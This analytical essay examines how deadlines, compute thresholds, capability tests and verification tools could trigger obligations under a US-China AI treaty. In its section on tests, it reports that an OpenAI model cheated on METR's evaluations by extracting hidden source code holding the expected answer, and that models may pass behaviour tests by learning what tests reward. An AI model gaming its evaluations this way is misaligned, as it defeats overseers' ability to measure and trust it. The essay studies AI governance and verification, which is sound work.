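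The organisers justified the year by citing forecasts that AI systems might be able to copy themselves across the internet without human help as early as late 2025, with 2027 as the median estimate. But a forecast can justify hurry without making a treaty feasible, and the organisers' own plans were more modest than the public text. Their FAQ suggests that by the end of 2026 the UN General Assembly might invite negotiations, or a group of willing states might launch them. CeSIA's funding proposal, *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, defines the highest level of success as a UN resolution that starts negotiations by the end of the year. It also warns that the call will quickly lose its force without follow-up.

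CeSIA planned around meetings already on the diplomatic calendar. It hoped for a G7 statement in June on preparing for a coordinated slowdown, a consultation on red lines at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, and a General Assembly resolution in September. The Global Dialogue is a new forum in which governments discuss AI with companies, scientists and civil society. The UN scheduled its first session for Geneva in July 2026 and a second for New York in 2027. The organisers of the Global Call wanted the Geneva session to produce a document listing clear and verifiable red lines. Yet *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was still asking states to agree on red lines.

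Meetings on a fixed timetable can continue for years without producing obligations. The international AI summit series, which met in Paris in 2025 and Delhi in 2026, has hosts planned through 2028. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* finds that informal governance, agendas that each host sets anew and a makeshift secretariat weaken the summits' influence on policy.

The campaign came closest to its goal during the General Assembly in September, when leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, appears to describe the same text, which he calls a declaration by 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre, who heads the Future of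 Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed such calls but thought them too weak for the situation. Neither account mentions the opening of treaty negotiations.

The day after the declaration, Trump told the Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not announced the kind of agreement the signatories wanted.

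The deadline may still have done some good. The organisers report contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops within six months. The same six dangers came up at every workshop, including loss of control, AI-driven cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction, and future negotiators could use that list. But this is the campaign's account of its own work, and the contacts were with governments willing to talk. The two governments whose agreement matters most for limits on frontier AI had never accepted the date.

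### The treaty on autonomous weapons

The deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, looked more realistic. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted states to conclude one by 2026. They could add it as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and regulates particular weapons in separate protocols, such as the one banning blinding lasers. The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026, so states were already scheduled to make a decision in the target year.

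By then even the treaty's supporters had given up on 2026. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority of states began the week backing a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish within a year. But the conference works by consensus, and the United States and Russia pressed for weaker wording. At about two o'clock on the last night, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to those words, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

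An expert group received a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). States will decide only after the drafting whether the text will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the mandate a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion, as did his government. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are understandable, since the expert group now has a text to produce, but either Russia or the United States can still prevent that text from becoming a treaty.

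States can easily keep a deadline if they are allowed to change what is due. The 2028 deadline stayed the same overnight, but what was due changed from a binding protocol to a draft of undecided status.

The deadline also mostly put pressure on the states that already wanted an agreement. As Friday turned into Saturday, the majority made one concession after another to get a result before everyone went home, while Russia and the United States could accept leaving with nothing. Jurist cites a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but that number made little difference under the consensus rule. An AI treaty between A and B would work the same way, because nobody can outvote either of them. If A is ahead and content to have no treaty, a deadline mainly puts pressure on B.

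Two days after the conference, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). That puts the deadline in late November 2027. Guterres had already given his farewell address to the General Assembly in September and will be out of office when the deadline arrives, so his successor will decide whether to press for it.

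### The record of the nuclear reviews

The NPT, which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, offers a much longer test of scheduled reviews. Its parties are supposed to meet every five years to check that the treaty is serving its purposes, and both AI drafts borrow the wording of this review clause. Scher and colleagues point out that the parties have never amended the treaty and have instead adapted it through consensus agreements at these review conferences. They describe a similar pattern for the Biological Weapons Convention, where five-yearly reviews have added non-binding confidence-building measures.

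Even this modest use of reviews often fails. The 2015 conference ended without an agreed final document. The pandemic delayed the 2020 conference until 2022, and it also ended without agreement. Even in one of the world's most widely accepted treaties, then, a review can be two years late, and holding it does not ensure a decision.

A failed review does less harm to the NPT than it would to a cap on AI training. If an NPT review conference ends without an agreed document, the ban on spreading nuclear weapons still covers the same weapons as before. A training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would also remain in force after a failed review, but it would gradually weaken because developers could do more with that amount of computation each year.

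One date in the NPT did produce a major decision. The treaty required its parties to decide after 25 years whether to keep it in force indefinitely or only for further fixed periods, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Unlike at the ordinary reviews, the parties could not leave the question open without putting the whole treaty in doubt, and a majority could decide it, so no single state had a veto.

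A and B could copy the first feature but not the second, because a majority of two states is both of them. They might, for example, agree that the training cap falls by half at every review unless both vote to keep it. A state that wanted the looser cap would then have to persuade the other, and could no longer keep that cap by letting the conference fail. It could still leave the treaty, or build up chips and models before the cap fell. Such a clause would also be harder to negotiate than an ordinary review conference, because each government would have to accept the tighter cap years before it knew which AI systems it was giving up.

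## Compute and capability thresholds

A threshold makes a new obligation depend on the AI systems themselves, whereas a date arrives whether or not AI has become more dangerous. Drafters can set a compute threshold, based on the amount of computation used in training, or a capability threshold, based on what a system can do in tests.

The MIRI draft agreement uses computation thresholds, though Scher and colleagues would prefer capability thresholds because governments worry about what the systems can do. Nobody can confidently predict a new system's capabilities before its developer trains it. The developer does have to decide beforehand roughly how much computation to pay for, and inspectors can compare that figure with the number of chips on the site.

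Computation can stand in for capability because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed earlier treaty proposals and found that most rely on this link. The paper treats a compute threshold as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. However, the link is only an observed pattern, and researchers disagree about whether to count just the main training run or also the computation used to improve and run the finished model.

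In the international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare, the lowest threshold at which rules begin ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000. Numerical limits have precedents in arms control. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

### The two lines in the MIRI draft agreement

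The MIRI draft sets a monitoring threshold at 10²² FLOP and a prohibition threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone may train a model below the monitoring threshold without telling the authorities. Between the two thresholds, the developer must report the run in advance, let officials examine the code and data, and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing before it starts.

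Models that already exist need a separate rule. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many of them. A treaty cannot recall the published weights, but the draft bans training these models further with more than 10²³ FLOP, which would prevent large improvements.

The two main lines fit together with the limit of 16 H100 chips for an unmonitored cluster. One H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second at the precision that the draft uses as its standard, so 16 of them perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. The time they need to reach each line follows by division:

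- 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63.2 million seconds, or 2.0 years

These times hold only if the chips never wait for data or for each other. Scher and colleagues assume half of full speed when they estimate training costs. At that speed, the same chips would need about two weeks and four years, respectively.

A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to cross the monitoring threshold by accident, and a cheater with 16 hidden chips would need years to complete a prohibited run. A cheater could link several such hidden clusters, so the draft also limits the speed of connections between chips in different places.

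### How better algorithms weaken a fixed line

Both times depend on how much computation a dangerous model takes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by two-thirds each year. If that continued after the treaty took effect, the computation needed to match a model at the prohibition line would be 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ after *t* years.

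| Years after the treaty takes effect | Computation needed to match a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at the start | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 731 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 244 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

Shortly after the fourth year, the compute needed to train a model as capable as those at the original ban's limit would fall below the monitoring threshold. Anyone with 16 chips could then train such a model in a week without telling anyone.

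Models just under the prohibition threshold would improve too. After one year, a lawful training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Some advances come suddenly, without the warning that steady progress gives. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A second invention of that size could make a compute threshold obsolete before a review conference had set its agenda.

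The draft's main defence is its restriction on research into algorithms. If the restriction worked perfectly, the treaty would stay in the first row of the table. As a second defence, officials would keep testing the models that developers train between the two thresholds, to learn how much capability a given amount of computation now produces. The technical body could then lower the thresholds for 30 days under the emergency power, or for longer if neither the United States nor China objected.

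How often the parties would have to agree on new thresholds depends on how outdated they can let the old ones become. Some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues want revisions as often as every couple of months. At the average rate, the computation needed for a given capability falls by about a sixth in two months, and by a factor of 27 in the three years between the MIRI draft's review conferences.

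The draft also contains a limited capability threshold. If monitoring reveals "worrisome" capabilities or behaviours, a term the draft does not define, the technical body may pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. This pause is probably the draft's fastest response to a surprise because it does not require renegotiating a numerical threshold, but it only covers runs that inspectors already know about.

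### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues centre their own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, on the capability finding. Crossing a compute threshold would trigger an examination of the model but would not in itself stop it. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would choose the threshold, decide how to count the computation and revise the figure over time. The proposal does not suggest a number.

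Once a model is above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies test it repeatedly during development, with at least partial access to its inner workings. They look for capabilities that could lead to a loss of human control, other serious malfunctions or malicious use. They may also ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a set level. Accredited private firms separately audit the developer's security and management.

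If the institutes then find that the model poses an unacceptable risk, the state where the developer works must make sure that development pauses. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models and would have to include the United States and China. Unlike several earlier proposals, it has no exemption for a joint international laboratory.

The finding halts only one model, which can put the leader at a disadvantage. Suppose A is ahead of its rival B, and an institute finds A's newest model too dangerous. A must stop work on that model, while B may continue until one of its own models is also found too dangerous. The leader would probably reach the threshold first and so have to stop first. A might accept this if B were far behind, but if B were only a few months behind, A would want the finding to bind both.

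The institutes would also have to trust each other's results. Because the deeper tests require security clearances and access to company secrets, each institute may be able to run them only on its own country's models. If so, Chinese experts could not check an American institute's findings on an American model. China had no official national institute in early 2025, although five Chinese organisations between them did similar work.

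### The case for if-then commitments

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a set measure if an AI system turns out to have a specified capability. Like other such commitments, it can appeal to governments that doubt the danger. It also lets companies keep training large models that pass the tests, which a plain cap on training compute would forbid.

An if-then commitment also gives people time to prepare. If A and B agree in 2027 what they will do about a model that can break into power grids, they can build the tests and safeguards before such a model exists. Companies have already used this reasoning. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, which pairs capability levels with required safeguards, in December 2023, when its models were well short of the highest levels.

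Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause, because the halt has to come before a developer trains the dangerous system and nobody can reliably predict when that will be. Once the system exists, limits on training are no longer enough, because running the finished model can do harm. Governments would also have to control its use, which would require much more intrusive inspections. If the model could do AI research, it might find algorithms that made the limits on hardware less effective.

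Some if-then commitments survive this objection, but their "if" must come well before the danger. Drafters would therefore set the test threshold low enough to leave a safety margin. The right margin depends on how fast capabilities improve between tests, which can be very fast. GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and a later OpenAI model scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). If a treaty had set its warning line at 40% and its danger line at 70%, OpenAI's models would have crossed both within three months. OpenAI responded to the rise in scores by planning as though every new model might reach the "high" level of cyber capability in its framework, without waiting for a test to confirm it.

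### Astra: a crossing that the developer noticed

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the next level, "critical". A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find unknown security flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general instruction. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the immediate measures, which included tighter security and a pause in any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

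Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this type of training, a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. The largest planned run was still on hold. These pauses were partly a response to a security incident in July, so they do not show what the test results alone would have led the company to do.

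On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It had restarted the large training run on 28 August, once new safety requirements were in place. A treaty clause that applied when a developer could not rule out the capability would have been triggered on 7 August. One that required a positive finding would have been triggered 25 days later, after the training run had restarted.

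Astra is encouraging evidence for capability thresholds in one respect, because OpenAI noticed the possible crossing before release and published it within a day. But reaching a firm finding took further testing and judgment. Astra scored 100% on a public test of whether it could exploit known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Experts also watched Astra break out of a well-defended browser and take full control of an operating system. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so someone still had to decide that these successes were representative.

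### Tests that stop measuring

Hacking ability is relatively easy to test because a break-in either works or does not. Governments that fear an intelligence explosion care more about how well AI can do AI research, which existing tests measure less well.

One common measure is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026), an American organisation that tests frontier models, tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result therefore depended on what METR did with the cheating:

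| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. If A and B had set their threshold at 40 hours, A could have used METR's standard method to report that Sol was safely below it, while B could have replied that a model able to break into the test was hardly less worrying than one able to pass it. In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) described other AI agents cheating in some of their apparently successful attempts at long tasks.

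METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way for an expert to form an opinion, but it would be difficult to write into a treaty, because relying on the trend could miss a model that departs from it.

Tests also stop working when models score too high for them to register further progress. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the AI company's assessment of its own models, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated in this way. The company still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. A company may reasonably revise its threshold as it learns more, but A could not let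 a developer in B do so while a treaty is in force.

Outside experts have had trouble determining whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. This tentative finding came nearly four months after the date it applied to, and METR had far more access to unpublished data than a foreign inspector could expect under most current proposals.

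The difficulty is even greater for misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes thought that Anthropic was probably right to call this risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They did not think the company's evidence came close to ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field has no settled way to measure whether a system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on tests of good behaviour because training has taught it what the tests reward.

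### What a rival government could see

All this evidence comes from companies that chose to publish it or gave an outsider access. The Chinese government learned that Astra might have crossed a threshold from a public statement on OpenAI's website. If OpenAI had said nothing, Chinese officials could not have tested the model, because it was available only inside the company. A government project would be even less visible, since it would have no customers to reassure and no reason to publish a framework.

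The outside reviews also depended on the developers' consent. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR says the approval did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it did not remove anything. These assurances may convince a Chinese official less than an American reader, because the official would be relying on an American company's account, checked by an American organisation with the company's permission.

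Publishing more would help, but the most informative results are often those a rival could use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other AI developers. METR could publish its general conclusions about risk, but readers could not follow much of the reasoning behind them. Such redactions are bound to keep evidence from Chinese developers too, so a treaty would have to give Beijing some of the material that Anthropic withheld.

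The conflict is more severe for hacking. During OpenAI's tests, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in V8 and used them in an attack. A working attack of this kind is the most convincing proof of a critical cyber capability, but if A handed it over before the flaws were repaired, B could use it as a weapon. If A waited for the repairs, B would receive its evidence weeks late.

A compute threshold avoids much of this. If the tools for these checks work, A can let B count chips and check the length of a training run without revealing what the model can do. But B then learns only how large the run was and has to guess how dangerous the model is.

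### "Shown to be dangerous" or "not shown to be safe"

The wording of a capability threshold determines what happens when tests are inconclusive. A clause can require a measure once a model has been shown to be dangerous, or unless it has been shown to be safe. Scholefield and colleagues use both forms. Their institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the pause follows if the institutes "determine" that it does. They do not explain what happens if the institutes can reach neither conclusion, as with many of the findings from 2026.

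An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose that A and B test 100 models, of which ten are really dangerous.

| Test result | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence of danger | 4 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 6 | 30 |
| Clear evidence of safety | 0 | 59 |

If the clause requires proof of danger, five models trigger it. Only one of these is a false alarm, but six dangerous models go ahead. If the clause requires proof of safety, 41 models trigger it, including all the dangerous ones, but 31 are false alarms. As tests saturate or models learn to cheat on them, more results become inconclusive, so the first version of the clause is triggered less often and the second more often.

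METR's reviews of Anthropic show how a clause's effect can depend on whether it requires proof of danger or proof of safety. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Two more reviews followed in the autumn. None of the three would have triggered a clause that required proof of danger, but any of them could have triggered one that applied unless safety was proven.

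Researchers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, assumes that policymakers will need proof of danger. A model that answers hard biology questions may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon, so he wants tests that would persuade a sceptic, such as a controlled trial of whether novices succeed with the model's help. Miotti and a co-author reply that AI developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety, as developers do in other high-risk industries. A developer gains from weak or slow tests if the law requires proof of danger, but has a reason to improve them if it requires proof of safety.

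I find the second incentive healthier, but proof of safety may be more than anyone can now supply.

The UK's AI Security Institute says that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. If that statement were taken literally, every frontier model would meet the treaty's condition on the first day, and the capability threshold would work like a ban.

A and B could attach different obligations to the two findings. An inconclusive result might bring in extra inspectors and delay a training run for 30 days, while clear evidence of danger would start the cap. OpenAI did something similar with Astra when it tightened security before it was sure of the result. In the invented example, 30 of the 31 false alarms would then each cause a month's delay, though a company with a rival close behind would consider that a significant loss.

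## Readiness of verification tools

A and B could also make the cap depend on their ability to check each other instead of on the models. Under the inspection clause, the cap begins once the inspectors' tools work. This trigger directly addresses the fear of secret cheating.

The tests in the third stage of the MIRI draft agreement imply that a change of phase would wait until the verification tools are ready. Plan A would not wait for the tools, but it also relies on them, and *Introducing Plan A* allows one to two years to prepare them. In both proposals, inspectors begin with a fairly simple check of whether the chips in a data centre are running finished models or training new ones.

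### What "ready" has to mean

No tool catches every violation, so a treaty has to define "ready" as something less than perfect. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, suggests that inspectors should be very likely to catch any cheating large enough to matter, and that their equipment should not make the data centre less secure. A and B might turn this into the following clause:

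> The tools are ready when, in trials against a hostile team, they detect at least 90% of undeclared training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP within 30 days of each run's start, raise no more than two unexplained false alarms a year, and do not disclose either Party's model weights or customer data.

The 30 days matter because a warning can prevent the model from being trained only if it arrives before the run ends. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips needs at least 117 days for 10²⁷ FLOP, so A would have almost three months left to object. With a million chips, B could finish in 12 days, and the same tools would be too slow.

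Whether 90% is enough depends on what a cheater stands to gain and lose. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography, under which cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If B would lose twice as much by getting caught as it would gain from a secret run, a detection rate slightly above 50% would deter it. But if B thinks that superintelligence would settle the rivalry for good, even 90% may be too low, because sanctions would matter little to a state that had already won.

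False alarms can also wreck a treaty. Cankaya expects the equipment to screen millions of workloads a day. If it made three million checks a day and wrongly raised the alarm once in a million, A and B would face about 1,100 false alarms a year, some caused merely by a cosmic ray flipping a bit. The treaty would soon collapse if A treated each one as cheating, but if A got used to ignoring them, B could hide a real violation among them. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that reliably determines whether an alarm came from error or malice.

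The clause protects weights and customer data because an inspector's device could also be used for spying. If the tools caught every violation but let B copy A's best model, B would consider them ready, but they would be useless to A. The trials need a hostile team because a real cheater could practise in secret on a copy of the equipment and then use only the attacks that worked.

### Which checks are nearer

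Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways of checking on large AI projects. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. The others use security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues think the checks that rely on people could give some assurance with relatively little preparation. A determined state could probably get around the technical checks until research, pilots and hostile testing have made much more progress.

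*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also concludes that most technical methods need years of research. The table combines its estimates with the weaknesses that the two reports identify.

| Check | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count the chips at declared sites and install cameras | At once | The host has to let them in |
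| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | After little preparation | A small, loyal team may keep the secret |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | After minor changes to existing technology | Developers are learning to train over slow connections |
| Secure devices added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version | The other side may find a way to tamper with them |
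| Rerunning a sample of the declared work | After years of research | It needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Security features inside the chips | After years of research | States may have to replace insecure chips, and may distrust the supplier |

The checks that can begin soonest need the most access. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet, so whether the tools are ready may depend on whether a government admits inspectors. Scher and colleagues take this approach in the MIRI draft, which gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips until engineers have developed tamper-resistant mechanisms that need fewer visits.

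How well a rule can be verified also depends on its subject. Harack and colleagues find that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project, while rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain only partly verifiable even after five years of serious effort. The November understanding on military decisions is in the harder category. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

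The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives a more optimistic list of what states can check now or soon, including how much computing capacity exists, where it is, and how much of it is used for training. Harack and colleagues are more cautious, partly because they assume a treaty may have to cover secret military work.

Verification tools that did everything described in Baker and colleagues' report could still miss a training run that the MIRI draft prohibits. The report covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but two thousand H100s could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in two months, ten times the draft's cap.

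### Running models or training them

Both proposals start with a check that could rely on slow connections. While a large model is being trained, its chips constantly exchange gradients, which are sets of corrections with one number for every number in the model. A finished model that answers customers mostly sends out text, which is far less data. Scher and Thiergart suggest arranging chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside.

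At ten million bytes a second, the slow connection would take about 28 hours to send one gradient for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter. Ordinary training needs many thousands of such exchanges. Inspectors could verify the speed limit by examining only the cables, without learning anything about the model.

The main threat to this check is a training method that exchanges far less data. Scher and Thiergart list advances in distributed training among the core difficulties of verification, and a treaty that banned large training runs would give cheaters a strong reason to pursue them. Reinforcement learning is another problem because much of it is running a model on practice tasks. A data centre that only ran models could do that part for a hidden cluster elsewhere.

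Cankaya doubts that coarse measures, such as the share of computing that goes to training, are enough against a state that cheats in secret, and wants evidence that identifies each piece of work. Under Plan A, the tools could therefore be ready for one phase but not the next. A slow connection may be enough to enforce a halt, but once training resumes under a shared ceiling, inspectors have to know which models the chips are training and what those models can do.

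### Pilots in 2026

The more detailed check has begun to move from theory to hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. Each tap computes a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the data. The rival state receives only the hashes, but it can later demand the data behind any of them, and the owner cannot substitute more innocent data.

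In the fuller system that Cankaya describes, the data behind a random sample of hashes then goes into a sealed set of computers inside the facility. These computers rerun the work and release only an answer in a form that both sides have agreed on, such as whether the work matched an approved model. With the cryptographic escrow that Harack and colleagues describe, a state could seal a false record from the start. Cankaya's system improves on this by taking the record directly from the cable.

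Random sampling works well against large violations. Suppose inspectors rerun one workload in a million, and a forbidden project consists of *n* workloads, each of which would fail the check. The chance that they rerun at least one of the project's workloads is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which is about 10% for a project of 100,000 workloads, 63% for a million and 95% for three million. However, the formula applies only to chips whose cables have taps.

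Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects in progress in 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that taps the traffic of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes the work. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team attacks the equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

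These are useful beginnings, but a country with two million chips, eight to a server, would have 250,000 servers to cover. According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, engineers do not yet know whether the light in an optical cable will stay strong enough after a tap splits it, or whether manufacturers can make enough taps with sufficient capacity. Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration of inference-only equipment on existing hardware. Kokotajlo wants companies to set up divisions to build such equipment, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

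In *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 petition that Kokotajlo mentioned on Lawfare's podcast, 1,171 AI company employees wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to set the pace of frontier AI deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that one kind of retrofit device would take less than two years to develop, so it could exist by now if someone had funded it in time. Plan A's one to two years is also an estimate for work that someone still has to do.

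### What 98.5% coverage can support

Even perfect taps cover only the chips that inspectors have found. Suppose B has two million H100-equivalents and inspectors have found 98.5% of them, the share that *Introducing Plan A* considers achievable. That leaves 30,000 unfound. At full speed, they would perform 30,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, operations a second and reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours.

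The same 30,000 chips matter much less under a looser cap. The last two columns of the table show how many chips could stay hidden before a forbidden run on them would take less than a year.

| Cap on a training run | Time for 30,000 hidden chips to reach it | Chips that may stay hidden | Share that inspectors must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.4 hours | 32 | 99.998% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.9 days | 320 | 99.98% |
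| 10²⁶ FLOP | 39 days | 3,200 | 99.84% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 390 days | 32,000 | 98.4% |

By this standard, 98.5% coverage is just enough for the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in the treaty between A and B, but far too low for the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft. The 30,000 missing chips would run more slowly in practice, but even at half speed they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day.

Plan A nevertheless estimates that the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to bring about an intelligence explosion. The nine hours refers to a single run above the cap, which is a violation, while the decade refers to building a system that could decide the rivalry. Many existing models are above 10²⁴ FLOP and none is a superintelligence, but the MIRI draft sets its cap low because nobody knows where the danger begins. American arms-control officials relied on a similar distinction when they asked whether they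 could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond.

The decade is also the less certain of the two figures because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds a year, then after two years 30,000 hidden chips could do as much as 270,000 could at the start. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress, but it would also have frontier companies publish their algorithms, which a secret project could copy.

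A also would not know that the figure was exactly 98.5%, because inspectors can count the chips they have found but have to estimate the total from sales and production records. If that estimate were off by 1% in either direction, the number of missing chips could be anywhere from 10,000 to 50,000.

A and B could respond by linking the cap to coverage. They might start at 10²⁷ FLOP when the inspectors have accounted for 98.4% of the estimated total, and move to 10²⁶ at 99.84%. Each cap would then begin when the tools could verify compliance with it. But a state that disliked the lower cap would have a reason to hide some of its chips.

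### The readiness veto

A state that opposes limits can always call the verification tools unready without lying, because honest engineers can always find flaws to report. If state A is ahead and wants no cap, it can spend very little on verification research and object to whatever tools state B's engineers produce.

The 1974 US-Soviet treaty capping the size of underground nuclear tests did not enter into force until 1990, largely because American officials argued that they could not measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. Both countries said they would keep to the cap in the meantime, which reduced the harm from the delay. In 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiment, each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and two years later they agreed on new checks. Amodo cites that experiment as an inspiration for work on AI.

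One defence is to agree on the test before anyone knows who will benefit from the result. The inspection clause required the tools to find at least nine of ten hidden runs, but ten trials are too few to settle an argument. Tools that catch 90% of runs would fail such a test 26% of the time, and tools that catch only 70% would pass it 15% of the time. With 100 hidden runs and a pass mark of 85, the better tools would fail about 4% of the time and the worse ones would pass less than 0.1% of the time. A and B could not afford 100 full-sized runs, so they would have to use smaller ones, and A might then object that the trial was unrealistic.

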